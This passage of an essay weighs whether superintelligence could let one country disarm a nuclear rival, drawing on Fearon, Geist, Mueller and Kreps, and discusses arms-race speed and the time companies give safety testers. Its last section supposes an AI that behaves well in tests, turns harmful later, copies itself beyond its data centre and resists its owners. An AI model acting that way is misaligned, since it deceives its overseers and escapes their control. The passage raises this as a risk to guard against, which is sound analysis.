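The case for sabotage is much weaker if a country can safely let its rival succeed. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a well-prepared nuclear power probably can. Before 1945, an army had to defeat the enemy's forces to reach the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy cities without winning a battle, which is why North Korea can deter an American invasion even though it has only 7% of America's population. A rival with superintelligence could have a far richer economy and better weapons and still be unable to invade a well-prepared nuclear power.

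To escape this danger, the leader would have to take away its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It would need either a first strike that destroyed or disabled practically every one of the rival's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could provide either.

A cyberattack might disable the rival's weapons or cut its leaders off from them. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear systems from outside networks more rigorously (air-gapping) and sending orders in random codes that sender and receiver both keep on paper. Malware can still cross an air gap. Stuxnet, for example, reached Iranian centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection, but it disabled only some of them. If an attack on nuclear forces left even a few missiles working, the attacker could lose several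 cities.

Finding every weapon would also be hard. Submarines and mobile launchers move, and a commander can choose their routes by flipping a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Decoys make the search harder still. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and 180 decoys, and the attacker can't tell them apart but can destroy 100 of the 200. On average ten launchers survive, and the chance that none does is less than one in a million. But an AI that noticed a small difference in heat or movement could ignore the decoys.

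Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that an AI could not reliably sort real weapons from fakes in this way. The attacker would have to combine readings from huge numbers of sensors, many of them incomplete or deliberately misleading. Geist draws on theoretical computer science to argue that some problems of this kind grow too fast for any computer to solve. Fearon broadly agrees, but claims only that the problem *may* be unsolvable. Even if no computer can solve every case, one might still find a good enough answer against a particular country's forces.

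Fearon's best argument is that nobody can rehearse a first strike, which would involve thousands of steps that all had to go right. If 1,000 independent steps were each 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. For a 99% chance, each step would have to be 99.999% reliable, and confirming that for a single step would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. An attacker could use backups and test some equipment separately, but it could not test how the enemy would react. Its leaders might get excellent odds from a simulation and still have no good way to check them.

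A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a superintelligence would also have to block the other ways a country can deliver nuclear weapons. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon also mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, and weapons hidden in the oceans or smuggled into the rival's territory in advance.

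He concludes that fear of China developing advanced AI first gives the United States no good reason to race recklessly or to attack China. He worries more that advanced AI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust. He also accepts that the country leading in AI could use it to take territory a nuclear power did not consider vital, or to win a conventional war against a country without nuclear weapons.

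### A rival many generations ahead

Shulman and Armstrong's argument suggests a weakness in this reassurance. Fearon's defences are meant to counter attacks that people can imagine now, but the leader they imagine, many generations of technology ahead, could have kinds of weapons that its rivals had never thought of.

He recognises the problem and compares it to "Calvinball", a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence is adequate and there is little left to discuss. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, though he considers this fanciful.

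Although it is reasonable to ask for more than an imagined superweapon before risking a war, the inability to describe a weapon in advance is weak evidence that nobody could build it. A physicist in 1900 could not have described an atomic bomb. Physical limits are better evidence, since a submarine in deep water stays hard to detect however clever the searcher is. Fearon and Geist can only partly say how close today's methods are to those limits.

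A rival's chances also depend on how much time it has to respond. Air-gapping a system or changing patrol routes may take months, but a new class of submarine takes many years. If an intelligence explosion moved quickly from research to usable weapons, a rival would have to rely largely on the forces it had at the start. A large and varied arsenal would give it a much better chance than a small one in a few known places. The leader would also need time to build and deploy its new weapons in large numbers.

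Fearon's argument is therefore strongest when a country strengthens its nuclear forces before an intelligence explosion begins, and when the explosion takes years to change what factories can produce. It is weakest when a small nuclear power faces a leader in AI that has automated its factories as well as its laboratories.

### When fear of a first strike is enough

War could break out even if Fearon is right about the technology. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the danger depends on what leaders expect AI to do. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, they may attack American AI projects even if they are wrong. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they saw no tolerable future without one.

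Attempts to remove the fear can create new dangers. A country that doubts its weapons would survive might keep more of them ready to fire, or hide some in places where it has less control over them. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker power might also be tempted to automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. These measures would make a first strike less attractive but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

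Mueller does not think war is the likely result. Leaders usually avoid wars that they expect to be very costly, and he sees no clear reason why disputes over AI should be different unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI could do for its armed forces, but admits that governments have little influence over such claims because companies use them to attract investors.

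His advice is hard to reconcile with preparing for an intelligence explosion. Governments that hear nothing about the danger will not spend money on safety or negotiate a treaty. They need to know both that superintelligence might be dangerous to everyone and that the case for an unstoppable first strike is weak.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the opening argument of her volume with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. During this period, governments know that AI matters but cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so they assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period. She also thinks AGI could make crises less dangerous by simulating, for example, how a rival would interpret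 a blockade.

Her argument is about speed combined with openness. She assumes governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and signs of how much computing power developers use. She also expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, a long period of uncertainty that she thinks a faster race could shorten.

Her proposal would work much less well during an intelligence explosion. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month-old report on a rival's AI would be as outdated as a two-and-a-half-year-old report is today. The uncertain period would be shorter, but governments would know less about their rivals during it and have less time to correct mistakes. The Cold War example also only partly supports her proposal, since satellites rather than a faster arms race dispelled the fear of a missile gap in 1961.

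Fearon's argument about rehearsals also weakens her hope for simulations. Wars between nuclear powers are so rare that nobody could check whether an AI's forecasts of them were accurate. A persuasive but wrong forecast might make leaders overconfident.

A faster race could also leave less time for safety tests. Miles Brundage, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, reports that in 2025 AI companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that safety work had become more efficient, but thinks competition explains some of the change.

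### Losing control at home

Sabotage could sometimes prevent a loss of control in another country. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to object if a government lets AI design its own successors with little supervision, and a rival might attack such a project for the same reason. But the rival would have to recognise the danger in time. If an AI behaved well in tests and turned harmful only later, foreign spies would probably be no better than its developers at spotting the danger. Once the AI had copied itself to other computers, destroying the original data centre would not stop it.

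A government that deters attacks on its AI also removes this outside check. Underground data centres and strong network defences would protect a dangerous project as well as a safe one. They might even help an AI that had escaped control resist its owners.

Nuclear retaliation offers still less protection against an AI that has escaped control. It deters governments because they have cities and people to lose, but such an AI might have no territory that anyone could threaten, and might not care about the country that built it. Fearon's and Mueller's arguments are about what one government can do to another. Fearon says he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, and Mueller leaves aside the possibility that AI might start a war by itself.

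Suppose deterrence keeps the United States and China from attacking each other, and each builds superintelligence. If each project has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Lowering that figure would take more careful work inside the projects, or an agreement not to finish them until they are safer.
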